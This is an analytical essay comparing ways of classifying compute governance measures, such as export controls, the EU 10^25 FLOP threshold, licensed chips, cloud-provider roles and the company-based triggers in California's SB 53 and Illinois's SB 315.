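Enforcement is hard to separate from allocation once it includes preventing violations. For example, refusing to sell chips to a company that seems likely to break the rules is both an allocation decision and a way to prevent a violation. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that regulators can use allocation to prevent violations and to penalize past ones. They note in one footnote that the categories "overlap and interact with each other", and in another that export controls are arguably, at least in part, a form of enforcement.

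The overlap also appears in shorter accounts of the triad. The official summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, lists limiting access as a way both to shape allocation and to enforce rules, and puts monitoring under both visibility and enforcement. Heim had combined these functions earlier, in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. He suggested that chips might go only to those who follow agreed rules. He also saw an advantage in cloud computing because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, which he said is much harder once a chip has left the country.

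One way to separate allocation from enforcement would be to ask whether a measure disadvantages people who obey every other rule. A speed limiter set at the legal limit doesn't disadvantage a law-abiding driver, but a ban on selling him a car does. By this test, American export controls are allocation, because a Chinese company that followed every rule on AI safety would still need a licence that it might not get. Cutting off a cloud customer that refuses a compulsory audit is enforcement. The test is less helpful for proposals whose legal context is unsettled. A networking cap is enforcement if the law already forbids large clusters. Otherwise the cap itself stops people from building them, including people with harmless plans, and it looks more like allocation.

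### The twelve test measures under the triad

The table sorts the twelve test measures by the paper's definitions, using the wider definition of enforcement. Sastry and colleagues did not do this sorting and might disagree with parts of it, but they discuss more than half of the measures, or similar ones, under at least one of the same headings.

| Measure | Capacity | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Allocation, arguably enforcement | Two categories |
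| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Allocation | One |
| Subsidies for chip plants | Allocation | One, loosely |
| Public compute for researchers | Allocation | One |
| EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Visibility and enforcement | Two, with a remainder |
| Cluster reporting | Visibility | One |
| Texas pause on grid connections | Allocation by effect only | None |
| Identity checks and limits on remote access | Visibility, allocation and enforcement | All three |
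| Location verification | Visibility and enforcement | Two |
| International chip registry | Visibility | One |
| Compute reserve | Allocation | One |
| Chips that need a licence to run | Enforcement and allocation | Two |

Six measures fit only one category, five fit two or more, and one fits none. The triad therefore doesn't meet the first criterion for a good classification, that categories exclude one another. The reasons vary, and some are less serious than others.

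The rule on remote access fits all three categories, partly because it contains several duties. Requiring exporters to keep records of identity checks is a visibility measure, and limiting how much computing power a data centre may provide to Chinese-owned companies is an allocation measure. The rule's official purpose, to stop companies from getting round existing controls, is enforcement. Classifying each duty separately would remove much of the overlap.

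Chips that need a licence can be used for either enforcement or allocation. An authority that refuses new licences only to owners who have broken the rules is enforcing those rules, while one that gives each owner a limited allowance regardless of conduct is rationing compute. Both systems could use identical chips, so the category depends on how the authority uses them.

Location verification is mainly useful for catching smugglers. It also gives officials limited visibility, since knowing that a chip is in Singapore doesn't show who is using it or for what.

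Another weakness is that none of the three capacities describes the main use of the EU threshold, where the law uses compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Commission gains visibility when developers notify it, and its power to fine them or restrict their models is enforcement, but neither involves control over anyone's chips. Classifying the threshold under visibility because notification comes first would leave out the duty to assess and reduce risks, which is arguably the point of the law.

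Subsidies for chip plants are allocation only in a loose sense, because a plant in Arizona can sell to the same customers as a plant in Taiwan. Sastry and colleagues discuss these subsidies as a way to speed up AI progress by helping manufacturers expand. They can still change who has the chips if total supply grows, or if a war or blockade cuts off Taiwan.

The Texas pause is the hardest case to classify. It delays large data centres, which affects when some companies get compute, so a definition based on what a government is *able* to do might include it. But Texas officials were worried about the electricity grid and were not trying to steer AI. If effects alone were enough, electricity prices, planning laws and taxes on imported steel would also count as allocation, and the category would have no clear boundary. The table omits the pause for that reason, but a reader interested in the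 supply of compute over the next few years might reasonably include it.

### Do capacities need to exclude one another?

One could object that the first criterion is the wrong one to apply here. A census helps a state collect taxes and plan schools, and it doesn't have to be classified under only one of these purposes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also allows overlap. It sorts research questions by capacity and by the part of the AI system they concern, and describes its capacities as "neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive".

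This reply is fair, but it changes how people should use the triad. They have to ask whether a measure provides visibility, whether it provides allocation and whether it provides enforcement, instead of asking which category it belongs to. In the terms of Nickerson and colleagues, the triad then has three dimensions with two characteristics each, yes and no. This gives eight combinations, and every measure has exactly one of them.

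Going by the table, four of the twelve measures provide allocation alone and two provide visibility alone. Two combine allocation with enforcement, two combine visibility with enforcement, one provides all three, and the Texas pause provides none. No measure provides enforcement alone or combines only visibility with allocation, though both are possible. A networking cap that backed up an existing ban on large clusters would provide enforcement alone, and a joint international project would combine allocation with some visibility.

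The three questions are useful because the capacities depend on one another. As Sastry and colleagues point out, nobody can punish a violation without knowing about it, so a minister who proposes a rule on training runs should also ask how officials would detect violations. For export controls, this question leads directly to location checks.

The triad can also help policymakers notice a different way to reach the same aim. The American controls are meant to make it harder for Chinese developers to build the most advanced models. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) suggests that the US could pursue this aim more precisely by exporting chips that communicate quickly with only a small number of other chips, which Chinese buyers could still use for smaller jobs. Such chips did not exist when the paper was written, so officials could not yet choose this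 option. But a minister who thought only about who should receive chips would be unlikely to think of it.

Counting the measures in force suggests a third use for the classification. Of the six that governments have fully adopted and kept, four change who has compute or where companies make it, and only the EU threshold provides much visibility. Registries and location checks are still proposals, and cluster reporting has ended. A different set of twelve measures would give a different count, so this one is a reason to look more closely rather than a finding about governments in general.

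The three questions leave out a policy's purpose. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call visibility, allocation and enforcement "goals" in their summary, and AISafety.info's *What is compute governance*, an introduction for beginners, calls them "ends". These labels are misleading because governments with very different aims may use the same one. For example, one government may use allocation to deny a rival's army advanced AI, and another may use it to help university researchers. The triad also doesn't distinguish between giving compute and taking it away, a distinction that Heim's earlier division into monitoring, restricting and promoting access made.

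The distinction between positive and negative redistribution restores some of the lost detail. Sastry and colleagues apply it to countries, but it also works within a country. Public compute for researchers is positive, and a reserve is negative while it buys chips and positive while it releases them. A minister comparing two allocation measures could then at least see whether they push in the same direction.

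Even then, answering the three questions takes judgement. Two officials would probably agree that cluster reporting provides visibility, but they might well disagree about whether export controls provide enforcement, since even those who defined the term say only that they arguably do. Other classifications avoid part of this difficulty by dropping allocation. *Beyond Training* (2026), for example, sorts twenty mechanisms for governing inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement, which leaves no obvious place for a public supercomputer or a subsidy.

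## Other classifications by function

At least three other schemes sort compute measures by what they do. A computer scientist made one to find out which proposals engineers could build. A group that wants governments to be able to halt large training runs made another, and researchers interested in how compute providers could help regulators made the third. None of the three has a category for allocation, and some familiar measures fall into quite different categories than they do in the triad.

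### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ansari collected proposals for hardware-level governance from the literature of 2022 to 2026 and merged those that overlapped, leaving 20 mechanisms. Seven are for monitoring (detecting what people use compute for), six are for verification (letting an outsider confirm that a claim about compute is true), and seven are for enforcement (constraining or penalising people who don't comply).

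A cloud company can monitor customers without their help, because it already records how many chips they rent, how much power those chips draw and how much data passes between them. Software can look for signs of AI training in those records. Software trained on data such as MIT's Supercloud records has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested how well it works on customers who disguise a training run as something else.

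Verification usually needs the developer's cooperation. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training and records the data used after each one. An inspector later picks two neighbouring copies, repeats the training between them on the same data, and checks that the result is consistent with the second copy. This tests the developer's account without repeating the whole run. Researchers have not yet proved such methods secure, or built a system that could handle the largest training runs at a reasonable cost.

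Enforcement includes things cloud companies do every day, such as suspending an account. It also includes proposals, such as one from the research organisation RAND that would slow a chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expired.

Such proofs count as a source of visibility in the triad, which has no separate category for verification. Treaties are a good reason to separate verification from visibility. A regulator can order a domestic company to hand over its records, but a rival government can't order that company to do so, and neither side would want to reveal its models. Each side would need a way to prove its claims while revealing as little else as possible.

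### How ready each mechanism is

Ansari also rates the mechanisms on a four-step scale of readiness, condensed from the nine technology readiness levels that engineers use.

| Rating | Readiness levels | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or systems in use | Billing records, inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Customer identity checks, location tracking by software |
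| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but no working prototype | Counting computation on the chip, proof of training |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear route to a product | Approval of training runs by several parties |

Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Some mechanisms have two ratings, such as software that recognises training runs, which is rated deployable when customers cooperate but only near-term when they try to fool it. The near-term rating for location tracking looks reasonable so far, given Nvidia's announcement about its Fleet Intelligence software about eight months later.

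Another set of ratings covers how well each mechanism would suit regulation within one country, an agreement between two states, a treaty with its own inspectors, and voluntary action by industry. Billing records and identity checks suit domestic regulation well. A treaty would rest mainly on counting computation on the chip, proof of training, a sealed processor that supervises the chip, off-switches, physical inspections, and controls on the chipmaking supply chain. The first four of these have no working prototype.

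Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature, and that the time to develop them may run out. Governments can make chip designers add such mechanisms only while a few firms make the advanced chips. This leverage fades by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and lasts until about 2036 in an optimistic one. The estimates cited earlier, which assume a start in December 2026, put widespread use of on-chip mechanisms between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, which would be early enough only in the optimistic scenario. These dates are rough and not based on a model of the chip industry.

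The conclusion holds less well for the last two of the six mechanisms. Inspectors could visit data centres now, and governments already restrict chipmaking equipment. Ansari rates those restrictions as deployable in the text but lists supply-chain controls only as near-term in the summary table. A treaty could therefore start with inspections and equipment controls. But inspectors can't watch every chip all the time, so a treaty that limited the computation in a training run would still need a reliable way to count it between visits.

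Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are one person's reading of published work, without a panel of experts or an independent review. Chip companies and intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Readiness also depends on the opponent. Signed firmware, which stops a chip from running altered control software, may stop a company from avoiding a reporting duty, but a state laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits. Even a state could hardly do that to thousands of chips one by one, so Ansari argues that treaty hardware, like nuclear safeguards, only has to make tampering detectable, not impossible.

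### Three places to intervene

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out the "Compute Pause Button", a plan to prevent any training run above an agreed amount of computation. It sorts the plan's mechanisms by "intervention point". Technical mechanisms are limits built into hardware. Traceability mechanisms are records of where chips and components go and who uses them. Regulatory mechanisms are legal rules on who may make, buy or export chips.

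They mention eleven mechanisms, but their overview table has ten:

- **Technical:** caps on the computation a chip may perform, licences that run out, limits on connecting chips, and model locking, which encrypts a trained model's weights until an outside body approves its release.
- **Traceability:** tracking of chipmaking tools and materials, a registry of chip production, a chain of custody for finished chips, and identity checks on cloud customers.
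- **Regulatory:** export controls and production limits.

The eleventh mechanism seems to be the flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), which a later part of the paper treats as a fifth technical mechanism. This sealed supervising processor, which also appears among Ansari's verification mechanisms, would monitor every instruction and data transfer on an AI chip. Engineers could use it to build the computation caps and the licences, so it is arguably a platform for other mechanisms, and ten may be the better count.

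Al Ramiah and colleagues then divide each mechanism into governance (setting the rules), enforcement (getting people to follow them) and verification (checking whether they did). They compare these to a tax code, employers withholding tax from wages, and an audit. The three parts also follow one another in time.

Under their proposal for production limits, for example, governments of chip-producing countries would agree on quotas for their manufacturers, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled medicines. A manufacturer that exceeded its quota could lose its production licence or its access to lithography machines. Inspectors would compare each factory's log of silicon wafers with its output and shipping records.

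Each mechanism has one intervention point and all three functions, so it covers three of the nine possible combinations. The functions therefore serve as a checklist for finding what a measure lacks. The American export controls, for example, have detailed rules and penalties but a weak way of checking where chips end up, which the Chip Security Act would try to improve. The checklist is less useful for telling measures apart, because every complete measure has all three functions.

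The intervention points have a different problem because a policy can fit more than one of them. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that traceability and regulation are closely intertwined. They call customer identity checks "a regulatory tool in origin" but file them under traceability because their main function here is to show who is using compute. This is sensible, but someone else could easily have filed them under regulation. The categories overlap because "technical" describes the means, "traceability" the result, and "regulatory" the source of authority. A compulsory chip registry produces traceability through a law. A technical cap on a chip's computation also needs a law, since chip companies have little reason to add one voluntarily.

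### Four roles for compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) classifies the roles that one kind of company, the compute provider, could play. Providers could act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and, in some cases, enforcers. Airlines already do similar work for governments by maintaining security plans, keeping passenger records, checking identities and refusing boarding.

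As a securer, a provider protects its data centres and its customers' models from attack. As a record keeper, it keeps information on who used how much compute. As a verifier, it checks a customer's identity or claims. For example, if a customer says it is training several small models, the provider could check that it isn't training one large model that the law requires it to report. As an enforcer, it slows or cuts off a customer's access. Heim and colleagues' category of providers includes technology companies that use their own data centres, so that a developer can't escape the rules by having no outside provider.

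Reporting to the government is separate from the four roles. A provider might store records for years and hand them over only in response to a warrant, or the law might require it to report every large training run. The triad groups both arrangements under visibility, although they affect customers' privacy very differently.

Heim and colleagues also judge how feasible the roles were in 2024:

| Role | Already feasible or likely to be | Not feasible yet |
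|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protection against opportunistic attackers | Protection against persistent experts with ample resources |
| Record keeper | Keeping usage and billing records | |
| Verifier | Checking identities, recognising large training runs, estimating their computation | Checking which data or code a customer used without seeing it |
| Enforcer | Closing a customer's account | Blocking a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data |

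Most of the roles contain both easy and hard tasks, so whether "verification" is feasible depends on the task. Ansari relied on this paper for several ratings, including those for billing records and account suspension, so agreement between Ansari and the paper is weak evidence that either is right.

The securer has no close equivalent in the triad or in Ansari's scheme, and none of the twelve test measures mainly protects models from theft. The role matters because thieves who copy a finished model don't need a training run, so they avoid every measure that depends on detecting or preventing one. The closest match in the other schemes is model locking, which would make stolen weights unusable without a key.

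### Why allocation disappears

Ansari searched proposals about hardware for mechanisms that could check or enforce compliance with regulations and treaties. Al Ramiah and colleagues wanted to stop certain training runs, and took most of their mechanisms from a list of ways to verify and enforce international agreements, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Public supercomputers and grants for chip plants don't check or restrict anything, and a plan to halt the largest training runs has no obvious use for them.

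Both schemes leave out only the part of allocation that provides compute. They still include many ways to withhold it, under other names. Ansari classifies export controls and production limits as enforcement, while Al Ramiah and colleagues classify them as regulatory.

The Pause Button paper does include public money, but as a means of enforcement. One of its historical models is Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 American programme that paid companies billions of dollars in advance to develop Covid-19 vaccines, but tied the money to milestones and regulatory requirements. Al Ramiah and colleagues call this soft enforcement, and suggest that governments could use access to funding or infrastructure to influence AI companies in a similar way. The American chip grants already work like this to some extent, because a company that accepts one must limit its expansion in China. A classification scheme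 with no category for allocation can therefore include a subsidy, but only through the conditions attached to it.

Heim and colleagues describe no role for a provider that gives compute away, but they think records of its use could help officials decide who should get it. If providers reported anonymous totals of compute use, officials could see which groups had too little and plan public facilities such as NAIRR accordingly.

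Leaving out policies that provide computing power keeps the scheme short and is harmless for researchers who design treaties. But a minister who used either scheme as a list of options would find nothing in it to suggest helping universities or poorer countries get computing power.

### The same measures in three schemes

The next table compares the triad with the schemes of Ansari and Al Ramiah and colleagues. It lists identity checks and limits on remote access separately because they are separate duties. It also adds two proposals to the test measures: production limits and the approval of training runs by several parties. Where the researchers don't discuss a measure, its place in the table follows from their definitions.

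| Measure | Triad | Ansari | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Allocation, arguably enforcement | Enforcement | Regulatory |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Allocation | Enforcement | Regulatory and traceability |
| Subsidies for chip plants | Allocation, loosely | None | None |
| Public compute for researchers | Allocation | None | None |
| EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Visibility and enforcement | Enforcement | None |
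| Cluster reporting | Visibility | Monitoring | Traceability |
| Texas pause on grid connections | None | None | None |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Visibility | Monitoring | Traceability |
| Limits on remote access | Allocation | Enforcement | Regulatory |
| Location verification | Visibility and enforcement | Monitoring | Traceability |
| International chip registry | Visibility | Monitoring | Traceability |
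| Compute reserve | Allocation | None | Regulatory, loosely |
| Chips that need a licence to run | Enforcement and allocation | All three | Technical |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Enforcement | Verification | Technical |
| Production limits | Allocation | Enforcement | Regulatory |

The four roles for compute providers would apply to only a few rows. Identity checks fall under both record keeping and verification, and limits on remote access fall under enforcement. A provider could also act as a verifier for the EU threshold by checking a developer's figures.

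The EU threshold does not fit any of the Pause Button's mechanisms because Al Ramiah and colleagues treat a compute threshold as the trigger for the whole system. The compute reserve counts as regulatory only because they define that category partly by how much compute is on the market. The Texas pause does not fit any category. Al Ramiah and colleagues do suggest that governments could cut off electricity to owners who break the rules on registering chips, but the Texas pause applies to everyone in the queue, whatever they have done.

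### Vague categories or measures with several jobs?

The classifications often group the same policies together under different names. Cluster reporting, identity checks and the registry all fall under visibility in the triad, monitoring in Ansari's classification, and traceability in that of Al Ramiah and colleagues. Likewise, export controls on chips, limits on remote access and production limits all fall under allocation in the triad, enforcement in Ansari's classification, and regulatory in the Pause Button plan. Controls on equipment nearly fit this pattern.

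The schemes classify measures that withhold compute differently because they use different criteria, not simply because their categories are vague. The triad is based on who ends up with compute, Ansari's scheme on constraining behaviour, and the regulatory category on legal authority. An American ban on selling a chip to a Chinese company changes who has compute, constrains the company and rests on a law, so all three descriptions are correct.

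Classifying export controls as "enforcement" is still a little awkward. Ansari defines enforcement as constraining or penalising non-compliant behaviour, but many companies that cannot buy the chips haven't broken any rule. Export controls are in this category because a scheme without an allocation category has no better place for them.

Other disagreements come from measures that do several jobs. Ansari illustrates mechanisms in all three categories with the same example, Petrie's design for chips that need a licence. Classifying the chip's parts separately would solve this, with the counter under monitoring, the licence check under verification, and the stop under enforcement.

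Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer" checks, also have more than one use. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes them both to give the public more oversight of advanced AI development and to close loopholes in export controls. All the schemes in the table still classify them as information-gathering measures, so schemes don't always disagree about a measure with two uses.

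In the remaining cases, the boundaries seem unclear. Requiring several parties to sign before a training run can start prevents runs they haven't approved, but it doesn't confirm that any claim is true. Ansari's own definition of enforcement includes preventing violations, so by that definition the measure belongs under enforcement, where the triad has it. One could defend the verification label by saying that the parties would check the developer's claims before signing, but the signature itself would still be enforcement.

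Ansari's scheme has a similar problem. It classifies "remote attestation via cryptographic licensing" as a verification mechanism and "remote performance degradation and disablement" as an enforcement mechanism, although both make a chip slow down or stop when its licence expires. It gives the EU threshold as an example of "compute licensing", although crossing the threshold brings duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, and doesn't require a licence. Two people using these definitions could reasonably classify all three differently.

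Neither Ansari nor Al Ramiah and colleagues report asking several people to sort the mechanisms independently. Such a test has to allow for luck. Two people who guessed among three equally common categories would agree on about a third of the measures. The usual correction is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

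If the two people agreed on 12 of the 15 measures in the table, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.7. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing. They would probably disagree mostly about licensed chips and multiparty approval, and rarely about the registry.

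## Classification by aim and by target

The classifications so far sort measures by function, meaning what they enable a government to do. People often confuse function with aim and target. A measure's aim is its purpose, such as safety, military advantage, a stronger domestic industry, fair access to computing or protection of the environment. Its target is what it applies to, which could be a chip, a facility, a compute provider, a developer, a model or a state. Two towns might both close a road to lorries, one to protect an old bridge and the other to win the votes of people who live beside the road. These measures have the same function and target but different aims.

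### One function, several aims

The US uses allocation to gain military advantage when it restricts chip exports, to support domestic industry when it subsidises chip plants, and to make access fairer when it lends researchers computing time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests using allocation for safety as well. Companies would get the newest AI chips only if they joined a safety regulation scheme, and they would have a strong reason to join because those chips are scarce.

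The same measure can serve opposed aims. A compute reserve could slow AI down for safety's sake, or help domestic companies catch up with foreign rivals. Chips that need a licence to run could help two rival states keep a treaty if both controlled the licences, but if only one did, it could shut down the other's data centres.

Policymakers can also pursue one aim through several functions. A government worried about dangerous models could make companies report their clusters, give safety researchers more compute, or require licensed chips. Aim and function are therefore separate dimensions in Nickerson and colleagues' sense, and we can't infer one from the other.

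### Stated and actual aims

Classifying measures by aim requires deciding whose account of the aim to believe. When the US Commerce Department introduced the chip export controls in October 2022, it cited China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the US must keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. These aims overlap, but a government concerned only with weapons and surveillance would try to separate military buyers from civilian ones, while a government that wanted to stay ahead would restrict both.

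The 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China suggests another aim, raising money. Limiting shipments to half the American volume suits a government that wants to stay ahead, but the 25 per cent fee raises money without making the chips less useful to an army. The sales might still serve a strategic aim if they kept Chinese developers from switching to Huawei's chips, but they would do that at least as well without the fee.

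The Texas pause on grid connections is harder to interpret. Governor Abbott's letter listed affordable energy, a reliable grid, water, jobs and national leadership in technology among his priorities, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). He also wanted information, and wrote that the audit was necessary because some data centres had not answered the utility regulator's survey on water and power, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The regulator had asked 377 companies and received 28 replies, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

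Companies in Texas now have to disclose their data centres' water and power use, tax breaks and owners, or the state will refuse to connect them to the grid. This gives officials some visibility into the data centres, but not into who is developing AI. The order also covers cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud storage, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

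Some Texans doubted that Abbott meant what he wrote. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called the order "all hat and no cattle". Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's opponent in the election, pointed out that he had spent months promoting Texas to data-centre companies, though she had her own reasons to say so. Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that industry leaders praised the audit, while policy watchers questioned how much it would slow the growth of data centres. The pause on grid approvals was apparently still in force almost four months later, so it was more than a gesture, but we can't tell from its length why Abbott ordered it.

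The exceptions are better evidence of the pause's aim. Data centres that generate all their own electricity are exempt, which fits a worry about the grid better than one about water, because those data centres still need cooling. But Abbott was acting through the bodies that control grid connections, so the exceptions may only reflect what those bodies had the power to block.

Two people sorting measures by stated aim would mostly agree, because they could look the aims up. If they sorted by actual aim, they would have to guess at motives, and a law that hundreds of legislators voted for may have no single motive.

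### What a measure is aimed at

"Target" is ambiguous too. A cigarette tax applies to packets, the manufacturer pays it, and lawmakers hope to change what smokers do. American export controls apply to chips based on their performance and destination, bind the exporter, and are meant to hold back Chinese developers and the Chinese army. The table therefore lists what makes each measure apply separately from who has to act. The aims listed are the stated ones or, for proposals, those supporters usually give.

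| Measure | Main aim | Applies because of | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Military advantage | Chip and state | Exporter |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Military advantage | Machine and state | Exporter |
| Subsidies for chip plants | Domestic industry | Facility | Manufacturer that takes the money |
| Public compute for researchers | Fair access | Research project | Public agency |
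| EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Safety | Model | Developer |
| Cluster reporting | Safety and security | Facility | Owner |
| Texas pause on grid connections | Grid, energy costs and water | Facility | Data-centre company |
| Identity checks and limits on remote access | Military advantage | Facility and customer's home state | Exporter, with the provider's help |
| Location verification | Military advantage | Chip | Chip maker or exporter |
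| International chip registry | Varies by proposal | Chip | Manufacturer and owners |
| Compute reserve | Varies by proposal | Pace of AI or state of the market | Public agency |
| Chips that need a licence to run | Safety, usually | Chip | Chip's owner |

The six kinds of target don't cover lithography machines or research projects, which are neither chips nor models. But the list is easy to extend, and the entries in the last two columns are less open to dispute than the aims.

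A rule that applies only above a fixed threshold encourages companies to design products just below it. Nvidia's A800 chip complied with the American limits of October 2022 but could still do complex AI work. It sold very well in China until the US tightened the limits a year later, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* recounts. Developers could also keep their models just below a threshold, which is one reason to look for another way to decide when a rule applies.

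### Rules triggered by a model or by a company

Of the measures in the table, only the EU threshold is triggered by a model, and none is triggered by a company's size or spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should mainly use company-based triggers. Their main example of a model-based trigger is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added the requirement that training cost at least $100 million.

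Ball and Ramakrishnan's simplest objection is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering and does better with more computing power per answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though OpenAI almost certainly used far less than 10^26 operations to train it. Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding one, according to research by Pistillo and Villalobos cited in *Beyond Training*.

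Another difficulty is deciding which computation to count. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and later refinement takes up 20 per cent of the total. The total is 9 × 10^25 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1 × 10^26, so the model crosses a threshold of 10^26 only if the law counts refinement. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask similar questions about failed runs that the developer restarts and about computation used to generate training data. They accept that these questions have answers, but expect states to answer them differently.

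*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting repeated computation and abandoned branches of development, because a developer could otherwise hide much of its work. It also recommends counting the "teacher" models that developers use to train smaller ones. An agreed standard of this kind would reduce the measurement problem, but it wouldn't make training compute a better guide to risk.

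The objection that seems strongest to me—

that some dangers don't come from any single model—is also the hardest to meet by adjusting a threshold. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a capable agent and the other knows about biological weapons.

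Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which American law often regulates at the level of the firm because their products change quickly and one failure can spread. Drug rules, by contrast, apply to individual products, which change little once they are on the market. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

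Others had defended compute thresholds before the paper appeared. In April 2025 the Institute for Law & AI considered them preferable to company-level thresholds for the time being, if lawmakers combined them with other measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training compute alone but lists its strengths: developers can estimate it before building a model, fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, and the data centre's operator may be able to check it. It also warns that company-level thresholds could catch huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

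A trigger based on AI spending largely avoids that last problem, since a supermarket chain spends little on developing advanced models. But it needs a definition of AI research. The sample law covers work that foreseeably aims at reasoning comparable to typical human cognition, and lawyers could argue at length about what that includes. Outsiders would also struggle to check what a company plans to spend.

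Ball and Ramakrishnan address two further objections. The first is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat firms under common control as one. The second is that dangerous capabilities might become cheap enough for small developers. They concede that they have no very good answer to this, beyond making critical infrastructure more resilient.

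Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* instead recommends defining the most advanced models by what they can do, because Epoch AI, a research group, expects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a serious flaw in triggers based on dangerous capabilities, because a developer that would come under the law by finding such a capability has a reason not to look for it. Compute and spending thresholds don't create that incentive.

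### The mixed triggers of California and Illinois

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses both kinds of trigger. The copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles the question in the example above. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so a company can't avoid this category by moving its sales to a subsidiary.

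All frontier developers must publish a short report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks of using models internally. The plan must cover internal governance and the security of unreleased models, both company-wide practices of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan want laws to address.

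Four imaginary companies show how this differs from the $1 billion spending trigger:

| Company | Revenue | AI research spending | Largest training run | SB 53 | $1 billion trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | $10 billion | $5 billion | 3 × 10^26 | All duties | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up | $100 million | $1.5 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Covered |
| Large company with efficient models | $10 billion | $2 billion | 5 × 10^25 | None | Covered |
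| Small laboratory | $20 million | $50 million | 10^25 | None | Not covered |

The two rules differ most in how they treat large companies with efficient models. They give the same result for a small laboratory, even if its model turns out to be dangerous. California's legislators noted in the law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

The revenue test limits how many companies face the heavier duties, no matter how many models pass 10^26 operations. But revenue is a better measure of a company's ability to bear the cost of regulation than of danger. In *What counts as an AI startup*, the venture capital firm a16z prefers revenue to compute for separating start-ups from larger developers. The firm invests in start-ups, so its investments would benefit from that choice.

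Illinois's SB 315 uses the same compute threshold, Maldonado reports, and applies its heaviest duty above the same revenue figure. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must have an independent auditor check their compliance every year, the first such requirement in the US, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and risk plans become compulsory a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

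If Illinois replaced the compute threshold in its law with a spending threshold, the law could keep the same aim and duties but would no longer be a compute policy. A classification limited to compute policies would then exclude it.

### Capacities crossed with targets

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues arrange the research questions in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* in a grid, with functions as rows and four targets as columns: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. Four of the functions apply to each target separately. The other two, turning goals into technical requirements and monitoring the wider AI industry, apply across all the targets.

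The compute column contains eight problem areas. The last column of the table adds test measures that would benefit from solutions.

| Capacity | Problem areas under compute | Related test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Defining which chips and clusters matter for training; telling kinds of workload apart | Export controls, EU threshold |
| Access | Providing compute | Public compute for researchers |
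| Verification | Checking where chips are; checking what they are computing | Location verification |
| Security | Using hardware to protect AI; making it resist tampering; enforcing limits on its use | Chips that need a licence to run |

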